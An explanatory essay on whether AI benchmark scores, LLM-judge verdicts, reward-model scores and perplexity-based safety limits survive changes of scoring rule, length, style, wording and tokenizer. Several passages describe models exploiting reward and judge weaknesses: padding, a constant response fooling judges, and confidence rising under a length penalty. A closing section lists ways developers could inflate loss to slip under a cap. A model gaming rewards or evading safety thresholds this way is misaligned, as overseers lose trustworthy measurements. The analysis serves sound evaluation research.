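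Adding a model to a benchmark can reverse the order of two others only if the tests disagree about which of the two is better. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt, 2024) treats tests as voters and models as candidates, and measures diversity by how much the tests disagree about the ranking. Among existing benchmarks, the more diverse ones had overall rankings that changed more after alterations that should have been irrelevant. A stable ranking may therefore only mean that the tests rank models similarly.

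### The same model under another scoring rule

Even with a fixed set of questions, someone has to decide how to score a model's output. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. The table gives some of the largest effects they found.

| Choice | Model | Score under the first option | Score under the second |
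|---|---|---|---|
| Read the answer from the model's text, or compare the probabilities it gives each option | Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| The same choice | Qwen3.6 | 85.9% | 59.2% |
| Divide by all questions, or only by those with a readable answer | Gemma-4 | 0.2% | 100% |
| Allow 16 tokens of output, or 5 | GPT-5.4 | 81.4% | 0.3% |

The first two rows both come from RedSage-Bench. Qwen3.6 leads by 40 points under one rule, and Gemma-4 leads by 27 points under the other. Berriche and colleagues consider neither rule better in general, so a developer could defend whichever one favours its model.

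Some of the other choices are plain mistakes. The 5-token limit was below the minimum that the service running GPT-5.4 accepts, so every request failed. The 0.3% came from stray letters in the error messages. In the third row, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. Scoring only the readable answers would also be easy to exploit, since a model could get full marks by giving unreadable answers whenever it was unsure.

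Berriche and colleagues then ran all the benchmarks with one standard set of choices, as far as each allowed. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. On a 100-question benchmark, the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47, so the order was closer to reversed than preserved. The new rankings also depend on choices, and Berriche and colleagues describe their system as a diagnostic tool, not a universally correct evaluator.

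They also report that a single component explains 95% of the variation in scores across 23 tasks, and conclude that most of the tasks measure the same broad ability. But they say they standardized the columns of a table with tasks as rows and models as columns. If that description is accurate, a large first component would mean that the models do poorly on the same tasks, which doesn't imply that the tasks rank the models alike. In two pairs of tasks that cover the same skills, the model rankings correlated only weakly (0.29 and 0.24).

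### Submitting only the best attempt

A developer can also raise its rank by choosing which models to enter. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the scores they wanted. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models.

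Every rating includes some random error, so picking the highest-rated version tends to favor one that was overrated. If 27 versions are equally good and random error gives their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain from picking the highest-rated one is real. The part due to error shrinks if the leaderboard keeps collecting votes after release, and disappears if it discards the earlier votes. Publishing every result would at least let readers see how many versions were tried.

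### Unevenly spaced ratings

Many leaderboards average the ratings that a person or an AI model gives to answers, for instance from 1 to 5, which treats the steps between ratings as equal. As with the cubed scores earlier, a different spacing can reverse which average is higher. In an example from Roberts, ratings of 4, 4 and 2 have a higher mean than 5, 3 and 1, but a lower mean if the ratings 1 to 5 become 30, 40, 65, 75 and 100.

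Medians avoid this problem, but a median of ratings from 1 to 5 takes few values, so many models would tie.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, propose a statistical model that uses the data to estimate the spacing between ratings. They say that leaderboards routinely assume even spacing and, citing earlier work by Liddell and Kruschke, that this assumption can reverse estimated effects. Their experiment corrects for several biases at once, so it doesn't show how often correcting the spacing alone changes a leaderboard.

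### Jumps that come from the metric

Claims about the pace of progress also depend on how a metric spaces its scores. Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities that seemed absent in smaller language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the metric often creates the jump. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently, it gets a whole 10-token answer right with probability *p*¹⁰, so a steady rise in *p* can look like a sudden jump in whole-answer accuracy.

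| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all 10 right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Progress that is steady in the first column appears in the second as a long flat stretch followed by a jump. Both columns rank the models in the same order, so comparing any two models cannot show which spacing is right.

The leap is still real for some users, since a phone number with nine correct digits out of ten doesn't work. The choice of metric also explains only some of these jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks where models stayed at chance level until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold, even on metrics that give credit for gradual improvement.

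### What "twice as fast" needs

Saying that progress is twice as fast as before means dividing one yearly gain by another. This requires only an interval scale, as does the ratio of two temperature rises.

Ho and colleagues' scale is of this type. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the fit to the data unchanged, and so does stretching the scale and adjusting the slopes to match. They fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, but calling GPT-5 1.66 times as capable would be meaningless, because the ratio would be 1.40 if the zero were one unit lower. By contrast, o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 wherever the zero is.

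In Ho and colleagues' figures, the best models improved by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. That ratio stays the same if the capability scale's unit or zero point changes, but it can change if the scale is converted to a nonlinear one. Ho and colleagues also estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it can do, as exp(3.69*C* − 4.58). If capability rises by a steady 0.55 units a year, the time horizon becomes 7.6 times as long each year, so each year's gain in hours is 7.6 times the previous year's, even though there is no acceleration on the capability scale.

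Whether progress has sped up can thus depend on whether someone plots capability, hours or the logarithm of hours. The S-shaped curve in Ho and colleagues' model determines the spacing of their scale, but they chose that curve mainly for simplicity. Their evidence for a change of pace is also modest. When they ran their detection method on simulated histories with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. The figure from the real data, 1.95, fell just short of their threshold of 2.

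### A measurement theory for AI

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI evaluation needs a formal theory that states each quantity's scale type and which changes preserve its meaning. Engineers who calculate failure risk in other industries rely on quantities with known scale types, so their methods can't safely use AI scores without this information. Perrier would combine the representational theory of Suppes and others with psychology's methods for measuring hidden traits and the physical sciences' work on shared standards.

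Safety testers often call one model safer than another because a smaller share of attacks get it to misbehave. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together justify such a comparison. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing, and the reported rates must measure them accurately. A medical trial that compared one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate would fail the first condition, however many patients it had. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons of attacks often make this kind of mistake.

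Perrier's proposal is an outline, and the hard part will be checking its assumptions against real systems. Perrier starts from the relation "is at least as capable as" and looks for numbers that preserve it. Such numbers exist only if the relation is transitive: if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. If capability at Go means beating the opponent more often than not, Zen and the two versions of AlphaGo violate this condition, so no single number for each program can represent their results.

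## Do judged scores survive changes of length, style and wording?

A letter of complaint has no single correct version, so developers can't score it against an answer key. To score such writing, they ask people which of two answers is better, ask a language model the same question (an LLM judge), or use a reward model trained on people's choices. The model being scored can pad its answers, put phrases in bold, sound more certain or reword sentences without adding information.

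### How length comes to earn a reward

Suppose people compare answers and choose the thorough ones, which are also the long ones. A reward for thoroughness and a reward for length then predict the same choices, so the comparisons can't determine which reward is right. That would take pairs such as a short, thorough answer against a long, repetitive one. A reward model trained on the original pairs may well learn to reward length. This does little harm while length and thoroughness go together. But a model trained on that reward can repeat itself more easily than it can learn more, so length stops indicating quality while still earning a reward.

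*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how answer length affected a benchmark's scores. AlpacaEval gives 805 instructions to the tested model and to a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, which also judges each pair of answers. The score is the tested model's win rate. The benchmark's designers randomized the order of the answers but didn't correct for the judge's preference for longer ones, because people in their data shared it. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit that preference. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

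### Removing length with a regression

Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

log-odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term.

The model term measures how good the tested model is compared with the baseline. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off when the difference is large. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability of winning when the length term is set to zero. For example, if the model, length and instruction terms are 0.2, 0.6 and 0, the predicted chance of winning is 69% with the length term and 55% without it.

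| Model | Win rate when asked to be concise, before and after length control | With no request, before and after | When asked for detail, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 41.9% | 50.0%, 50.0% | 64.3%, 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 23.0% | 18.3%, 23.7% | 24.6%, 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 18.2% | 15.7%, 25.3% | 24.4%, 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4%, 15.8% | 9.2%, 19.3% | 12.8%, 22.0% |

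The correction worked well for the first two models. For Claude 2.1, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 15.2 points to 12.1. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap grew slightly in points but shrank relative to the win rate. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. One version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places.

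### Why statistical control is not a guarantee

A length-invariant metric gives a padded answer the same score as an unpadded one, whoever wrote them. The regression gives a weaker guarantee because it subtracts an estimate of how much length has affected the judge in a particular collection of answers. Someone who can influence that collection can therefore influence the correction.

Correcting for length can inflate the scores of deliberately shortened answers. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the many losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at full length. This raised the win rate from 3.7% before length correction to 25.9% after it. Penalizing large length effects in the regression reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than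 three times the uncorrected one.

The estimate can also be unreliable for models that weren't tuned to exploit it. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that it is reliable only if every model has written both long and short answers, which AlpacaEval doesn't check. If a model always writes long answers, we can't tell from its results how shorter ones would score.

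The regression also corrects only for the features it includes. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a program giving the same irrelevant response to every instruction achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. It also got top-ranked scores on two other benchmarks with LLM judges, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench. A fixed response can't show any ability to follow instructions, so its high scores came entirely from a weakness in the judging. The same weakness could raise the score of a model that does answer the questions, which would be much harder to notice.

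### What people vote for

People's votes also depend on presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a similar correction for Chatbot Arena. Adjusting for length and markdown (the code that produces headings, lists and bold text) changed the ranking. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds to the correction.

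*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from an arena backed by the French government. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were the most stable correlates of winning after controlling for other features. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and LLM judges, and found that answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

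Correcting for style can determine which model ranks first. In *RSI Arena* (2026), people voted between language models, several of them trained by other AI models. Without style control, NVIDIA Instruct led with a rating of 1,134, compared with 1,041 for the model trained by Astra. With style control, the two were about level, at 1,054 and 1,061 respectively. In a later round between the leading models, NVIDIA Instruct won 39 of its 65 direct contests with the Astra-trained model and lost 18.

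These results are compatible. The votes show that people preferred NVIDIA Instruct's answers as written. The adjusted ratings estimate what people would have preferred if the answers had been alike in style, but nobody voted on answers like that.

### Current judges mark padding down

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested current LLM judges on pairs where one answer was known to be better. They altered one answer, counted how many verdicts changed, and subtracted the changes that occurred when the same prompt was merely repeated. The table gives the remaining changes per 100 verdicts.

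| Judge | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer | Emotional tone on either answer | Invented citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (older) | 16 | 7 | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 19 | 38 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 14 | 29 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 13 | 31 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 17 | 35 | 26 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 10 | 35 | 29 |

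GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, so padding could make a worse answer win. The five current judges mark padded answers down, despite instructions to ignore length. A test that padded only the worse answer would show almost none of this bias, because that answer would lose anyway.

A model can rarely raise its score with these judges by padding, which makes them harder to game. They are less useful for measuring quality, because a better answer can still lose for reasons that were supposed not to matter. It is unclear whether those reasons really don't matter here. In the padding and tone tests, both original answers were correct and the better one was mainly clearer. Filler or an angry tone may have made it less clear, and Lukassen and colleagues had no human judgements of the altered answers to check this.

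Other audits also found that length has less effect on the newest judges. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) fitted a length effect for fifteen judges and found the frontier ones nearly neutral, so correcting them made little difference and occasionally did slight harm. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it audited. But many evaluations still use older or cheaper judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers in which one version was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no facts. Llama 3.3 chose the longer version more often than the shorter one by 44 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by 40 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored the shorter version by 12 points.

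Soumik found a larger effect for formatting. When two answers had the same content, four of his five judges strongly preferred the one in markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The sample is too small to tell 57% from an even split, but most of the judges favored markdown much more than the annotators did.

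Confident answers also tend to win. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), an answer's assertiveness predicted the judges' verdicts with 64.9% accuracy, compared with 61.2% for formatting and 58.7% for verbosity. Depth predicted them almost as well (64.7%), and confident answers may also be deeper, so these figures don't show that tone caused the verdicts.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on four benchmarks and found that none was reliable on all of them. On most of the benchmarks, layout changes such as blank lines and extra spaces hurt accuracy more than paraphrasing did. The lowest result for paraphrasing was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40% on student essays. That figure comes from ten essays and counts only exact matches on a six-point scale, so a judge that was always one point off would score zero.

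Judged scores also depend on how the judge's prompt is worded. *JudgeSense* (2026) reworded the prompt without changing the material being judged. Across 25 judges, agreement fell on all four kinds of task, and it fell most when the judge had to rate on an ordered scale. A developer who can choose the judge's prompt therefore has another easy way to affect the result.

### Rewording the input to a reward model

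Counting changed verdicts misses shifts in score that leave the verdict the same. Lukassen and colleagues also tested models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. With cues such as a citation or an emotional tone, the typical model kept its verdict on about a fifth of prompts while its probability moved by more than 0.10. These shifts are harmless if only the winning option matters, but they would affect KL-regularized training, which uses the gaps between scores.

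*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on RewardBench, where each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer and the model should score the better one higher. It altered the prompts and answers with 28 transformations that should not change which answer is better.

| Kind of transformation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Ten quotation marks on each side of the text; spaces around punctuation; a meaningless phrase at the end |
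| Imitations of everyday noise | Paraphrase by a language model; translation into Spanish and back; typing errors |
| Changes for one subject | New variable names in code; a different format for the final answer in mathematics; prompts that try to get round safety training |

All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy when the data was transformed, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. The most accurate model of its type on the original data lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

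In RewardBench's mathematics questions, every better answer gave its result in a box, and every worse one gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut a model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, so some of its apparent skill at mathematics came from recognizing the box.

Most of the transformations change both answers in the same way, so the test records no failure if quotation marks add 2 points to both scores. But a model in training could add quotation marks only to its own answers and gain the 2 points. Wu and colleagues found transformations that barely affected accuracy but changed the scores drastically.

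As a remedy, they trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. For each answer, training minimizes

(score − target)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)²,

with α set to 10 in the main experiments.

| Subject | Standard training: accuracy before and after the transformations | Paraphrase training: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 78.3% | 90.5%, 82.6% |
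| Harder chat | 70.6%, 54.1% | 66.4%, 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6%, 75.3% | 78.9%, 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 65.9% | 84.9%, 69.1% |

Training the reward model on paraphrases reduced the accuracy it lost on transformed answers in every subject, and most of the benefit came on transformations that weren't in the training data. But accuracy on the original answers fell by 1.7 to 5.7 points, and on safety questions the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate even on transformed answers. Wu and colleagues also used the two reward models to choose among 64 answers. The paraphrase-trained model's choices won up to 59% of comparisons judged by another language model.

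Later studies disagree about how much reward models depend on wording. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that even the best ones are sensitive to the writing style of particular language models, so a model's answers may score higher because their phrasing is familiar. But in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models' preferences persisted when another model paraphrased every answer. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) covers models that judge a robot's behaviour against a written task. Many general-purpose models changed their judgement when the task was reworded. Models trained specifically to give rewards were much steadier, though a steady model can still be consistently wrong.

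### Fixing length can shift the problem to confidence

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a per-token penalty from its reward. With the strongest penalty, the average answer fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the confidence the model expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

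Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedging takes words, and that reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident. Removing the reward for length thus made confident wording more attractive. They tested only one small model, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

A check on a fixed set of answers can miss such a shift. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four starting models that share the same reward, the same correction and the same test answers. Training leads to a different outcome for each, from real improvement to harm, yet every score computed on the test answers is identical. The proof holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every test answer. To tell the outcomes apart, the tester has to examine what each model writes after training, including features that the correction didn't target. Lamparth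 and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with all the evidence needed to do this.

They also re-examined a published method for removing length bias from reward models. Across five reward models, the method cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037, measured over pooled answers to different prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models favoured shorter ones after the correction. Developers choose between answers to the same prompt, so the pooled figure overstated the method's success.

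### When style is part of the answer

A useful metric can't ignore length completely. Soumik also compared full answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges chose the full answer at least 88% of the time, and rightly, because the cuts removed content.

Layout and tone can also make an answer better. Numbered steps are easier to follow while repairing a bicycle, and a frightened patient may need a gentler explanation than a doctor does. *RMGAP* (2026) includes prompts that call for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition of armed robbery or an explanation of it for teenagers. A reward model that ignored style could not tell which of these answers suits which prompt. The best reward model in the paper's results averaged about 70%.

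The meaning of Chatbot Arena's style control is disputed. LMSYS accepts that style affects what people prefer, and presents the correction as a way to separate the effects of style and content. But if models that write good answers also format them well, the regression may remove some credit for quality along with the credit for formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* notes that the original study couldn't determine whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with sentiment control, since positive answers may also tend to be better. *Style Outweighs Substance*, by contrast, finds that LLM judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

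Someone therefore has to decide which changes preserve the substance. In most of these studies, a language model made the changes and researchers checked some of them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't strictly guarantee their paraphrases have the same meaning as the originals. Dev and colleagues' software lets a person accept, edit or reject each altered answer. This makes it clearer who is responsible for the decision, but doesn't settle what should count as the same answer.

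Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, argue that rewriting answers can invalidate the human preferences a test uses as its standard, because people who preferred an answer partly for its style might not prefer it in another style. Li and colleagues therefore rewrite answers from existing benchmarks only when both answers in a pair came from the same model and there is an objective way to tell which is better. This makes the tests sounder but excludes the open-ended questions for which developers most need a judge.

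## Do numerical limits in AI safety rules survive what developers can change?

Converting both drivers' speeds and the speed limit from miles to kilometres per hour doesn't change who is speeding. In general, applying the same increasing function to a metric and its cut-off leaves every case on the same side of the cut-off. A threshold therefore requires only an ordinal scale, which is less than a mean or a rate of progress requires.

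But "no faster than 50" has no definite meaning without a unit, just as "Stendhal weighed 150" had none. The limit also needs one fixed instrument for everybody. A speedometer counts turns of the wheels, so a driver who fits larger wheels covers more road with each turn and sees a lower speed. And getting under the limit should require driving more slowly. If *M* is the metric and *c* the cut-off, the rule survives when

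*M*(*a*) < *c* exactly when *M*(*b*) < *c*, for any *a* and *b* with the same substance.

This condition is weaker than requiring the metric itself to survive. If a driver's tricks can lower the reading by at most 2, they can change the verdict only for cars going between 50 and 52. As with the exam's pass mark, only cases near the limit are a concern.

A developer facing a safety limit usually gains if a model looks less capable than it is, whereas exam candidates wanted to look better than they were.

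### A limit on how well a model predicts text

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (The Next Web, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). Labs that want to slow down together need a way to specify how far each may go. Pachocki proposed one that November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

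The measure comes from pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Researchers score the model on text it hasn't seen by averaging −log *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. They call this average the log-perplexity or the pretraining loss, and its exponential is the perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 7 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better prediction. Perplexity rises whenever its logarithm does, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

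OpenAI uses its own internal source code as the test text. In a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff explained that they know this code is not public, so a model can't have memorized it. They also warned that if the test text is too similar to the training data, better memorization looks like greater intelligence.

Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, reports Pachocki's figures for log-perplexity, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came with models below 0.8. After OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread. Pachocki expects further abilities that will change the field between 0.68 and 0.7, but he doesn't know which ones and thinks that perhaps nobody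 is testing for them.

Pachocki proposes that developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor models had reached a named milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. The next limit would then apply. Pachocki argues that benchmarks for particular tasks soon become too easy, while perplexity has remained a consistent measure for years. Developers can also calculate it before reinforcement learning begins.

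The limits might soon apply. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. If the faster rate continued, the next models would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

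### Choosing the number

To set a cut-off, someone has to know what models can do at each level, and the order of the models isn't enough to determine that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. A much older comment in *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* similarly argued that, on a standard test text, nothing obvious about a loss of 0.80 bits per character would make a model useful when one at 0.90 was largely useless.

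Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows how low the figure can go. Even a perfect predictor makes some errors, because programmers make choices that can't be predicted from earlier in the file. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the error that a model could remove, but if the floor were zero, the same step would remove about a tenth. Equal steps on the scale may therefore represent very different amounts of improvement, which isn't a problem for a single limit but makes it hard to space a series of them.

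### One text, several perplexities

Perplexity is an average per token, and developers choose the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose a model gives a 1,000-byte text a probability of 2⁻⁷⁰⁰, so its loss on the whole text is 700 bits. The table shows what the perplexity would be with different tokenizers.

| Tokens in the text | Bits per token | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
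|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 11.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 (one for each byte) | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The text is equally probable in each row, so the models predict it equally well. Yet a rule against perplexities below 8 would forbid the first model and allow the second. Each longer token covers more text, just as each turn of the driver's larger wheels covers more road. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warns against comparing perplexities across vocabularies. Changing the tokenizer of a finished model takes extra work, but a developer has to choose one for every new model anyway.

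Dividing the total log loss by the text's length in bytes removes the problem, because that length doesn't depend on the tokenizer. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) used a tokenizer-independent log-perplexity to compare models from different developers.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's figures have this property. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that they may not be corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the test code into just 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 under the old one. The published figures put GPT-4o only about 0.006 below GPT-4, so an uncorrected chart would hide most of the progress between them.

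Anthropic's loss figures, published in December, use different text and units from OpenAI's. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that only the shapes of the two labs' curves can be compared. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023 and GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99, but this doesn't show that Claude 1 predicts better. A token of code usually covers several bytes, so the gap is about the size we would expect if Anthropic divides by bytes and OpenAI by tokens. The same gap could also appear if Anthropic's text were easier to predict.

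Even if developers used a common unit, they could choose which text to measure perplexity on. Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well models predict 546 kinds of English and code, because they didn't want to assume that perplexity on one kind carries over to the others. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this objection to OpenAI's chart. Recent models train on more code, so their perplexity on code may have fallen faster than their general ability rose. Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

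Ivanov's results suggest that the choice between broad mixtures of text matters little. He measured models' perplexity on three mixtures (web text, code and miscellaneous material), all written after the models' training data ended. The perplexities on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed when he switched between them. The correlation was sometimes weaker on single datasets, so his results give less support to a rule based on one company's source code than to a rule based on a broad mixture.

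A shared limit also requires deciding who keeps the test. OpenAI can't give its private code to rivals without spoiling its value as unseen text. If each lab chooses its own text, the labs will be measuring themselves against the same limit with different tests.

### What reinforcement learning adds

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's disclosure and published Anthropic's own losses in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most detailed account of the argument is *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

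The first drawback is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. The table compares losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Losses can be compared only within a company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
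| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. A loss threshold can't work unless models with lower loss also score higher, and changing the unit, the text used to measure loss, or the cut-off wouldn't fix the order. Anthropic's last two models are also in the wrong order, although the 1.6-point difference could easily be noise.

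According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, most of the benchmarks behind Anthropic's version of the index are internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. This difference could distort comparisons between the companies, but it hardly explains a gap of 15.5 points between two OpenAI models.

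Pachocki had already acknowledged in his post that reasoning through a chain of thought greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, and he intended his limits to use other measurements too. The disagreement is about whether loss should be the main basis of the system or one warning sign among several.

The two kinds of measure can also show different rates of progress. METR found no acceleration in the public capability index to match the one in OpenAI's loss. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that this might be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that was reviewed less than its usual reports.

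### How much a cap could slow

Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when perplexity stays the same. He took 19 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and the log-perplexity of the pretrained model it was built on. The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores.

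At a fixed perplexity, the predicted score rises by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so the fixed-perplexity rate is 52% of the group's rate (interval 35% to 75%). If the same held under a cap, progress would continue at about half its previous speed. Ivanov points out that this doesn't make the proposal bad, since half speed might be the right amount of slowing.

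The 52% is relative to the open-weight frontier and isn't direct evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. Ivanov isn't sure that it applies to them, especially if a cap left reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as the only ways forward. Labs would then put more effort into those methods, and progress at fixed perplexity could speed up, so Ivanov describes halving as the most a cap could achieve. A cap could also have a larger effect than the estimate suggests, because some of the gains may come from training on the outputs of stronger closed models. If the cap held those models back too, there would be less to copy.

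### Looking worse on purpose

Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer can make loss look worse without making the final product worse. According to 机器之心, the methods include:

- changing how quickly the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining
- adding other goals to the training objective, or replacing next-token prediction with a method such as text diffusion
- leaving a mismatch between the format of the test text and the format the model trained on.

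None of these requires a lab to intend to cheat. A lab with several reasonable options has a reason to prefer the one with the higher loss.

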